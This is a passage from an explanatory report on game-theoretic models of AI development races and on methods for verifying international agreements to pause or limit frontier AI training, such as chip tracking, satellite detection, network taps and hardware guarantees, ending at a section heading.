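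In Fudenberg and Koh's stopping game, added danger can raise the limit on how long the race lasts if danger persists after development ends. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.01 and grows 2.7-fold per unit of time, with a scaling gain of 0.5 and a discount rate of 0.1. If all danger ends when both firms stop, adding a constant 0.1 to the hazard lowers the limit from 3.9 units of time to 3.7. If the danger persists, the same addition raises the limit from 2.3 units to 3.0, because the firms have less of a future to protect.

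Unavoidable danger also tightens the disclosure requirement. Adding a background hazard of 0.1, which continues whether or not the firms race, to the baseline for ω* cuts the longest average lag from 15 to 7.5, because the hazard reduces the expected value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate. An equal increase in only the hazard from development would raise the lag to 17. A finding that AI is more dangerous could therefore tighten or loosen the disclosure requirement, depending on whether stopping development would remove the danger.

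This result does not carry over to Gan's game. Adding 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster in every case, including a joint pause, shortens the response window the countries need from 6.9 months to 5.2. The extra risk hurts a country that has successfully broken out the most, since it has the most to lose. The effect of persistent danger therefore depends on whether the parties compare continuing streams of profit or the value of a single contest for control.

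Greater danger can make firms more willing to stop, but it also leaves less time to prevent a disaster. In the stopping game, raising the hazard, λ, from 1 to 1.5 increases the longest average lag that firms will accept from 15 to 25. Yet for news of a stop to have at least a 50% chance of arriving before a disaster, the average lag can be no more than 1/λ, which falls from 1 unit to 0.67. At an average lag of 25, the chance is only 2.6%. If disclosure is meant to keep people safe, greater danger therefore requires faster news, even though the firms in this model would accept slower news.

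## When can more transparency weaken an agreement?

Faster news and closer monitoring can make restraint harder to sustain when a firm doubts that its rival will ever stop, when rivals learn that they are nearly level, or when inspectors learn more than they came to check. In the models covered so far, they sometimes cost money but never had this effect.

### Waiting for proof that the rival has stopped

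In the stopping game, both firms were rational and each knew that the other was too. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever it learns. A developer convinced that the danger was small might behave this way. Trust, ℓ, is the odds that the rival is rational, or *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that it is. Odds of 0.09 therefore mean a probability of about 8%.

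With the same inputs as before, including a hazard of 1, racing forever is worth 1.18 to a firm, and stopping while its rival never stops is worth 0.74. A firm that stops therefore risks losing 0.44. Whether it should take that risk depends on how much it trusts its rival and how much it would gain by stopping if the rival were rational.

Suppose the firms plan to stop together on an agreed date. A wary firm could race on past the date and stop only when news confirmed that its rival had stopped. That protects it from a rival that never stops. But if the rival did stop on time, the firm has exposed itself to needless danger while it waited. It does better to keep to the date if

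ℓ ≥ (V_R − V_0)/(1/r − V_W)

Here V_R is the value of racing forever, V_0 is the value of stopping when the rival never stops, and V_W is the value of waiting for news when the rival has already stopped. Faster news makes waiting more valuable, so it raises the trust that a joint stop requires. With these inputs, the trust threshold is about 0.087 × (0.6 + ω) when the news rate ω is at least 0.25, and stays at 0.074 when ω is lower.

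Alternatively, one firm could stop first and count on a rational rival to follow when it hears. If V_S is the value of stopping first beside a rational rival, this is worthwhile when

ℓ ≥ (V_R − V_0)/(V_S − V_R)

Faster news brings the rival's response sooner, which raises V_S and lowers this threshold.

The table applies both tests at odds of 0.09. The third and fourth columns are multiplied by the odds, and each product must reach 0.44 for the firm to stop in the corresponding way.

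| News rate ω | Average lag | Cost of waiting for proof | Gain from stopping first | What rational firms do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.50 | 0.11 | Stop together or race forever |
| 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.32 | Race forever |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.46 | Stopping first is worthwhile |

The joint stop fails when ω, the rate at which proof arrives, exceeds about 0.43, because proof then comes soon enough that each firm would rather wait for it. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when ω reaches about 1.79. Between those rates, which correspond to average lags of 2.3 and 0.56, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement without making it worthwhile for any firm to stop first, as a larger improvement would.

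No amount of transparency makes up for too little trust. Even if the rival learned instantly that the firm had stopped, stopping first would be worthwhile only if the chance that the rival is rational were at least about 4.7% (odds of 0.049), because knowing about the stop does not make the rival respond. This minimum is low because racing is worth so little at a hazard of 1. At a hazard of 0.6, the minimum chance would be about 13%.

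Faster news does harm only within a narrow range of trust. With a hazard of 1, each firm must put the chance that its rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. Below that range, a joint stop is impossible at any news rate, and above it, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the joint stop fails. With a hazard of 0.6, the range is about 34% to 42%, which is still narrow but seems a more plausible level of trust between rival governments.

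Low trust does more harm across the whole range. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once stopping first is worthwhile, there is an upper limit on the chance that two rational firms both race forever. At odds of 0.09, that limit is about 90% when ω is 2 and 30% when news is instant. At even odds with instant news, it is 0.2%.

These results also depend on stops being permanent. If a firm could resume, one that stopped while its rival continued would lose ground only until it found out. Finding out sooner would reduce that loss, so faster information would probably support a joint pause instead of undermining it. A pause would also let trust grow. Katzke and Futerman suggest that verification's main role could be to establish some initial trust, which would strengthen as each state watched the other comply. Firms that stop only once, and permanently, have no history of compliance on which to build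 that trust.

### Learning that a rival is close

Information about how capable a rival is can have a different effect from news that the rival has stopped. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines this effect in a model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

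A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range of capability, μ, determines how much a team can gain by cutting corners. When μ is 1, the strongest possible team taking every precaution would only tie with the weakest possible team taking none. When μ is larger, skill matters more.

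Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity *e* | Range of capability μ | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

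It is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. A team that does not know whether it is ahead has an even chance of winning without cutting corners, so it risks a lot by cutting them. Whether it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities or only their own depends on μ and the level of enmity. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer its rival is. When teams know only their own, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are closely matched, so sharing information about capabilities becomes more dangerous than keeping it private. Sharing is safer when enmity is low and μ is small.

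In that model, the state with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A state whose score exceeds its rival's by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 both states have an equal chance of winning, and as *m* grows the result approaches that of the original model. At *m* = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and a state with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time.

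The more luck affects who wins, the better openness compares with secrecy. If a small lead does not guarantee victory, close rivals gain less by sacrificing safety for it, while states that discover a large gap can still take fewer risks. For example, at an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m*, which rises as luck matters less, is above 6. Even without any luck, the risk is almost the same in both cases, about 49% by the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*. Openness can therefore add very little risk, and it adds none when luck matters enough.

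Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would not build one, so better information might have slowed that race. But after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States sped up a satellite programme that President Eisenhower had not treated as urgent. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to do the same.

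The missile race fits the model less well. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. According to the model, discovering such a large lead should have calmed the race, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Momentum or domestic politics may explain the build-up. If so, information about the gap mattered less than the model implies.

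The teams in these models also have no agreement to keep and cannot promise restraint or respond to a breach, so the results are weak evidence on whether news of compliance helps. They are more relevant to what happens if an agreement collapses. Two developers who had exchanged full reports on their unreleased models would then know exactly how close they were to each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when a new technology refines an existing one and when developers can foresee what further effort will achieve. AI development seems to fit that description as long as more computing power reliably produces more capable models.

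This conflicts with the earlier games, in which the parties need to know the gap between them to judge how quickly they must detect a breach. An independent evaluator could hold the detailed results and tell each side only whether the other had crossed an agreed limit. The evaluator could also calculate the detection deadline, although changes in the deadline would give the parties some idea of how close they were.

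### When inspection exposes secrets

Gan's monitoring game leaves out the secrets that inspections expose. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that exposing these secrets is the main obstacle to arms control, while the cost of inspectors is usually negligible. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it and can respond with war or its own arms build-up. A deal holds only if monitoring makes detection likely enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

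Suppose deterrence requires a 60% chance of detecting a breach, but any access that gives more than a 50% chance would also show the inspecting state where to strike. No level of access would satisfy both sides. The inspecting state might sincerely promise not to use what it learned, but it could not bind itself to that promise.

If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspecting state would know about a breach at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so neither side would be worse off for having signed. Coe and Vaynman conclude that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare, and that something must also stop states from allowing enough inspection.

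The argument has been tested on three sets of negotiations, including those over Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended these weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the sites it blocked were presidential palaces or belonged to the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

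Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could reveal a breach. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so limits on air forces needed inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the head of the Admiralty feared exposing "the bareness of the cupboard". Inspections would also have shown France how little Britain's promise of protection was worth.

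During the Cold War, a new method of inspection made an agreement possible. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. It and the Soviet Union later settled on narrower access. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The sensor might miss some breaches, but both governments thought it would catch enough.

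Coe and Vaynman calculate that these arms races account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. The problem was therefore present in very costly races, but it did not necessarily cause all of the spending. Governments can also exaggerate the danger of inspection. Before signing the missile treaty, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had resisted inspectors mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would barely affect the balance of power.

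### Which AI secrets would inspectors see?

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this argument to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor training runs above a certain size. To confirm that a run stayed below that size, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, the network layout, records of how busy the chips were, and details of the training itself. Together these would show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were, and which data centres supported national security work.

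The most sensitive item is probably a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model, whereas an inspector who saw a missile would still need a factory to build one. If a follower obtained the leader's weights, the six-month gap in Gan's baseline would disappear, and a breach is hardest to deter when neither country is ahead.

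Algorithms would give a thief less of what they need, but they are easier to steal because an inspector could remember an important idea. In Gan's game, a faster flow of such ideas shortens the response window, so if inspections leaked algorithms, more monitoring would be needed to deter a breach. Under Plan A, the proposed five-year pause, developers would already have published these algorithms.

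Military uses of AI are the hardest to separate from civilian ones, because a cluster that trains commercial models can also analyse intelligence or help plan operations. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence, because developing it would require the largest data centres, and states could keep military systems elsewhere. That would help only while training has to happen at a few enormous sites, and they acknowledge that more efficient algorithms or training spread across many sites would make control harder.

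Better technology does not necessarily ease the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that tools such as small satellites and AI can improve espionage as well as verification. Daley adds that an inspected state must consider what a rival could infer from stored records using future AI systems as well as today's. If the state shares less as a result, the rival has more doubt and may demand more access.

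### Can a check reveal compliance and little else?

An AI equivalent of the missile sensor would show whether a developer had kept to the agreement without revealing its models or methods, or showing rivals how close they were. A firm could still refuse to stop until the sensor showed that its rival had stopped.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to build such a check. Confidential computing uses a chip's security features to protect the data being processed and to produce evidence of what software the chip ran. Some versions are already common, but a country might not trust chips designed by its rival's companies. Devices outside the chips could be easier to trust because engineers from both countries could examine them. Some of these devices could also be added to existing data centres.

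Suppose two countries have agreed to limit the size of training runs. They could check compliance using a system made from parts that Baker and colleagues describe. Engineers from both sides inspect a recording device and install it on the network that connects the chips in a declared data centre. As the chips exchange data, the device stores either the data or a fingerprint, a short code that would almost certainly change if the data did. The developer then declares which code, data and models it used.

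The developer sends those files to a small cluster of computers, which both sides have vetted and can guard, rather than to its rival. The cluster repeats randomly chosen parts of the declared work and compares the results with the device's record. The inspectors learn only whether the two match. If the developer had secretly run something else, the network would have carried traffic that did not come from the declared work.

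Every step still has problems. Chips do not always produce exactly the same result when repeating a calculation, so the comparison has to allow small differences without letting a cheater exploit them. A developer might also design its declared code and data to pass a partial rerun. Each country would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a way to copy files from the device or the trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but expected that a determined state could evade both chip features and external devices until researchers made substantial progress.

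Such equipment was still at an early stage in 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" to capture a cluster's traffic for later checking. The design is schematic, and other tools would have to analyze the recorded traffic to assess compliance.

Cryptographic proofs would rely less on guarded equipment. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could in principle prove that it had followed a rule while keeping its weights secret. But *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems can take hundreds of seconds to generate a proof for a single answer from a model with billions of parameters. Training a model takes vastly more computation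 than producing one answer.

The faster alternative from Anchuri and colleagues proves less. The developer first commits to a full record of the calculation, using a code that prevents it from changing the record later. The checker then picks random paths through the calculation, from the answer back to the input, and the developer reveals only the entries along them. If 5% of the entries were wrong and the checker opened 60 at random, it would miss every error only about 5% of the time, but it would probably miss a single altered entry among millions. The method instead relies on statistical differences between the records of models that behave differently. This could expose a developer that substituted another model, but it would not show whether the developer was also training a model elsewhere.

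There may also be limits that better engineering cannot remove. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes the ideal check as both zero-knowledge and much quicker than the original computation. It cites earlier results showing that quick checks are limited for computations that query an outside component, even when nothing has to stay secret.

Even a perfect check would reveal something each time it reported. Daley notes that a series of simple reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and records of power use. He wants developers to be able to see what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. Recent research has measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but he considers this unproven against a hostile state.

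A neutral inspector could withhold the details from both sides without new technology, much as METR already withholds some of what it learns at Anthropic. Coe and Vaynman list this among the most promising ways around the problem, but it works only if neither side can recruit the inspectors. The United States reportedly used United Nations inspectors in Iraq to spy.

Governments would also have to decide how much doubt to accept, because checks that reveal less information usually provide weaker evidence of compliance. In early 1963, according to Daley, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no technical finding required either number. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

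## What can inspectors check, and how soon would they notice a breach?

Inspectors can check a promise to pause AI development only after someone turns it into claims about things they can count, visit or measure. *Summary* (2026), a verification guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reduces the task to where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips exist, where each one is, what it is running, which models it has trained, and whether the declaration left anything out.

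Some claims are much narrower, such as the claim that the model running on certain chips is a specific one that has passed agreed tests. This example comes from *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* by Amodo, a group that builds verification tools and so has an interest in their use. Some tools can check several rules and others only one, so Amodo wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most.

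If a country declares fifty data centres, inspectors can check whether the declaration is correct by visiting all fifty or a random sample. Those visits would not show whether it is complete, because a fifty-first data centre would not be on the list. Baker and colleagues' scheme checks correctness and completeness separately. For declared work, inspectors check that the models came from the training described and have the required properties. For undeclared work, they check that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that nobody has hidden chips elsewhere.

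It is easier for inspectors to check that the list is correct than that it is complete, because a sample of the list is evidence about the rest of it, while finding omissions requires searching everything not on the list. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, notes that existing rules in the EU, the United States and China rely on self-reporting, which does not replace outside verification.

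### What methods are available?

The development times below are estimates from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). They assume strong political support and count from when work begins. In the last column, the entry for location checks comes from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The other entries follow from how each method works.

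| Method | What it can show | Intrusion | Development time | When a breach could first show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and production records | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Low | Under 1 year | At the next audit |
| Location checks by response delay | Roughly where a chip is | Low | 2–4 years | In near real time |
| Satellite images | Large sites, including those under construction | None on the ground | Under 1 year | When an analyst recognises the site |
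| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present | High | Under 1 year | At the next visit |
| Power and network measurements | Whether chips are doing their usual work | Moderate, with brief access to code | Under 2 years | When the pattern changes |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | That the chips cannot join a large training run | Moderate | Under 1 year | When someone alters the links |
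| Re-running samples of training | Whether declared training happened as described | High, unless a trusted cluster protects the files | 1–5 years | When a sample fails to match |
| Sealed processors beside AI chips | What a chip has done, or that it obeys a limit | Moderate | 2–5 years | At the next report |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews can expose almost any kind of breach and need little new technology, but nobody can predict when an insider will speak.

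In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections and interviews seem to fit under oversight, re-running declared training under proof, and monitoring equipment in chips or data centres under infrastructure. The researchers consider the approaches complementary, but warn that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that finding ones both the US and China would accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and industry.

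Baker and colleagues divide verification into six layers: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. They intend each layer to be able to verify compliance alone once fully built, so that a country would have to defeat all six to cheat. The last three rely on people and could start soonest, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are.

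### Where are the chips?

Inspectors can follow new chips more easily than old ones. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Inspectors at these few companies' plants could record each chip as it left and follow it to a declared data centre. If production became impossible to track, the parties could halt it.

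The chips already in use are a larger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's public data, which cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to particular facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million untraced.

That would be about 5% of the stock. If a secret project had a constant 5% of the compute it could otherwise use, cooperation in *Agreements Have a Clock* would end around month 45 instead of month 18.9, by the same calculation that gave month 59 for a 1% share. But the missing million chips are spread around the world, many probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide, and intelligence agencies may know where some are. The estimate still shows how much the agreement's length depends on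 the first count of chips, which would have to happen before or soon after the pause began.

Once inspectors know which chips exist, they can check remotely whether the chips have moved. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the method fails if someone extracts that key. Avellar and Grunewald think export authorities could introduce such checks within about a year. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years because they assume a tougher opponent, a state with physical access to the chips and billions of dollars to spend. Inspectors would learn little from these checks about chips in transit or storage, and nothing about what a chip is computing.

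Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. An owner who had passed the chips on would have trouble complying, and the return deadline would limit how long the discrepancy could stay hidden.

Inspectors can visit instead, count the chips and compare serial numbers with the registry. They also need to test that the machines work. According to a 2026 US indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas of the missing servers. Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring sites between visits with cameras and joint control of the entrances, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at missile factories.

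### Would anyone find a hidden data centre?

Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building covering only 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and an installation of 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

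The evidence for this limit is weak. It comes mainly from one image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a state might be able to conceal a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger number would be difficult to hide.

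Power records have similar limits. By an estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 100 kilowatts. Factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That is an average of 150 kilowatts, which many commercial buildings use. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use.

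False alarms could outnumber real findings. A method that wrongly flagged 1% of 500 sites would produce five false alarms each month. In Gan's baseline, a rate of just 0.0319 true findings a month, or about one every 31 months, is enough to deter a breach. Inspectors would need another way to check each alarm before a government restarted the AI race because of it.

Whistleblowers are most useful where physical signs are weakest, such as at small sites, but small sites also have fewer people who could talk. Suppose a secret project employs 200 people, each equally likely to give inspectors a credible report. Their reports would provide the findings needed for deterrence if each person had about a 1 in 520 chance of reporting in a year. That chance would have to be about 1 in 87 to keep the chance of a successful breakout below 10%. A government could choose staff who were much less likely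 to talk, so these figures are better evidence of the value of protecting whistleblowers than of how many would come forward.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need. Some need little or none, some need the suspected country's consent, and some need rules about the hardware itself. Satellites and intelligence still work when a country shuts inspectors out, so they matter even in an agreement with extensive inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest the agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, so that obstruction, at least, would be detected at once.

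### What are the declared chips doing?

Verification is simplest when a data centre has no power, because there is no computation to inspect. But shutdowns are costly, so most proposals are designed to let permitted work continue.

Training a very large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data rapidly, while a much smaller group can run a finished one. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of about 128 but allow very little data to pass between groups. They would need to examine the network and install cameras, but not read the developer's code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if an agreement is needed soon. However, the limit could block permitted uses that move more data, such as generating video, and it might not prevent training if new methods need less communication.

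Inspectors could also infer what the chips are computing from outside measurements. Ansari reports that classifiers using power, network and chip-activity data recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the computing providers were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against an owner who is trying to mislead them. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors briefly read the code while measuring approved work, then return only if the measurements change.

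Inspectors can get stronger evidence by re-running samples, using the recorders and trusted cluster described in the previous section. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a similar combination of special-purpose monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also proposes a similar combination, and its design requires developers to commit to their records before they learn which parts inspectors will check.

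Re-running a larger sample catches a false declaration sooner. If 1% of the declared work were false and inspectors re-ran 20 randomly chosen pieces a month, they would expect to find 0.2 false pieces a month. That is just above the 0.192 needed at the start of Gan's pause to hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10%. The calculation assumes that a re-run always exposes a false piece and that the breach happens on declared chips.

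Inspectors would then have to add up the verified work and see whether enough chip time was left over for a forbidden run. This sum is inexact because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 operations in theory (1 followed by 25 zeros) may take 1.5 × 10^25 in practice. The difference of 5 × 10^24 is five times the total that the strictest proposed agreement would allow in a single training run. Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to better estimate the computation a declared job should need.

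Chips that counted their own operations could narrow this gap, and chips that enforced a limit could make some inspections unnecessary. H100s already have counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years to develop secure versions and 4 more years to put enough of them into use. The whole process would therefore take five and a half to eight years, longer than Gan's three-year pause and possibly longer than Plan A's five-year one.

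Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. He also worries that chip production may spread to more companies and countries before the mechanisms are ready. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because giving inspectors more access can substitute for technology. For example, inspectors who could read all the code would not need secure counters, but they would see the secrets that governments refuse inspections to protect.

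### How low can a training limit be?

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the verification methods in eight proposals for governing AI internationally. On-site inspectors appear in seven of the proposals, satellites in six, whistleblower protections in five and re-running declared work in three. The proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues set strict limits on training but include no method for finding hidden sites.

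Only four of the eight proposals set numerical limits. Scher and colleagues (2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit at 10^25, and Aguirre would set it at 10^27, as would Miotti and colleagues. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues would also monitor training runs from 10^22 operations, and the two proposals with the 10^27 limit would require a licence from 10^25.

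How quickly a hidden cluster could break a limit depends on which limit is chosen. The times below assume that each H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum.

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 80 years |
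| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Satellites would probably miss a cluster of 1,000 chips, which could exceed the lowest limit in a month. Even if satellites could detect a cluster of 10,000, inspectors would have only three days to find it before it exceeded that limit. If an agreement sets a low limit, the chips therefore have to be found and secured before it takes effect. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors would have years to find a cluster of 10,000 chips, but developers could legally train much more powerful models.

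A model trained with slightly more than 10^24 operations would break the limit but could still be far behind the most capable models that existed before the agreement. The table gives the shortest time to a violation, and a breakout to a decisive lead would probably take much longer.

Limits on a cluster's speed can guarantee some warning of a breach at declared sites. Miotti and colleagues would cap a cluster at 10^19 operations a second, so reaching 10^27 operations would take at least 3.2 years. Aguirre's cap of 10^20 a second would reduce that to 116 days. Inspectors can check the size of a declared cluster in advance, but they can confirm a run's total operations only during or after the run.

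### What do compute checks miss?

Limits on training work only as long as the number of operations is a good guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations. If the number needed halved every year, a capability that once took 10^25 operations would take 1.25 × 10^24 after three years. The parties would have to lower the limit eightfold to block equally capable models, and the clusters they were looking for would become smaller and harder to find. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of an agreement do.

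Governments could try to slow this progress by restricting the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, aimed at secret projects, declared high-risk organisations, declared chips and the wider spread of dangerous knowledge. Research leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre, so these checks would probably have to rely more on watching people, which would make them more intrusive.

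Developers may also learn to train one model across many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that they could then combine clusters of about 5,000 chips, each too small to look threatening, for one large training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, and think inspectors may have to monitor sites with only hundreds of chips.

A model can also improve without another large training run. Developers can give it further training in particular skills, let it compute for longer before it answers, or run many copies that work together on research. Scher and colleagues would set a separate limit of 10^23 operations for later training, but a training total doesn't measure how a developer runs the finished model. Chips that stay in use during a pause, as in Gan's game, could therefore help a country cheat without a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart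 suggest keeping a model's weights in a secure data centre and monitoring how the model is used there, which would require far more access than counting chips.

### Which kind of agreement gives a cheat the smallest head start?

Inspectors could use a secure processor, sealed in with an AI chip, to prove what the chip has done or to stop it from breaking the rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare these uses in *Part III* of their study of such processors, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. In a verification-based agreement, the processors only report, and countries respond to breaches themselves. In a ruleset-based agreement, the processors block forbidden work, and no country can change the rules alone.

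Aarne and Petrie argue that reporting usually gives the first country to cheat a smaller lead than blocking does. With reporting, the rival's chips are unrestricted, so it can respond as soon as it learns of the breach. With blocking, a country that had secretly found a way around the restrictions could get ahead while its rival was still working out how to unlock its own chips. Slow restarts shorten the agreement in Gan's game, so even a short delay in unlocking chips would be harmful.

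Aarne and Petrie test whether a head start is worth taking with a simple model. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth *U*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If *d* is the chance of catastrophe in a race and *p* is the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe, the agreement holds when

*U* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

If winning is worth at most 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%, the agreement holds as long as the first country to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning. Fast detection keeps that chance near 50%. But if winning were worth 2, the limit would fall to 56%, and if it were worth more than about 2.2, even instant detection would not deter cheating.

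They write that the danger alone would deter cheating, whatever the head start, if *d* exceeded 1/*U*, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/*U*. At *U* = 1.5, the threshold is a 33% chance of catastrophe rather than 67%, so the agreement is easier to sustain than they suggest. On the other hand, they assume that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, and they acknowledge that racing would be more tempting if losing were less bad.

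They also make an exception for breaches that could be decisive before anyone could respond, where blocking would be safer than reporting. But if reports arrived in near real time, such a breach would have to succeed within hours, which they consider implausible at present. Another weakness of a verification-based agreement is that if it collapsed, both countries would have large stocks of unrestricted chips ready for a race. In Aarne and Petrie's model that danger discourages cheating, though in Gan's it can also discourage responding to it.

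### How long may detection take?

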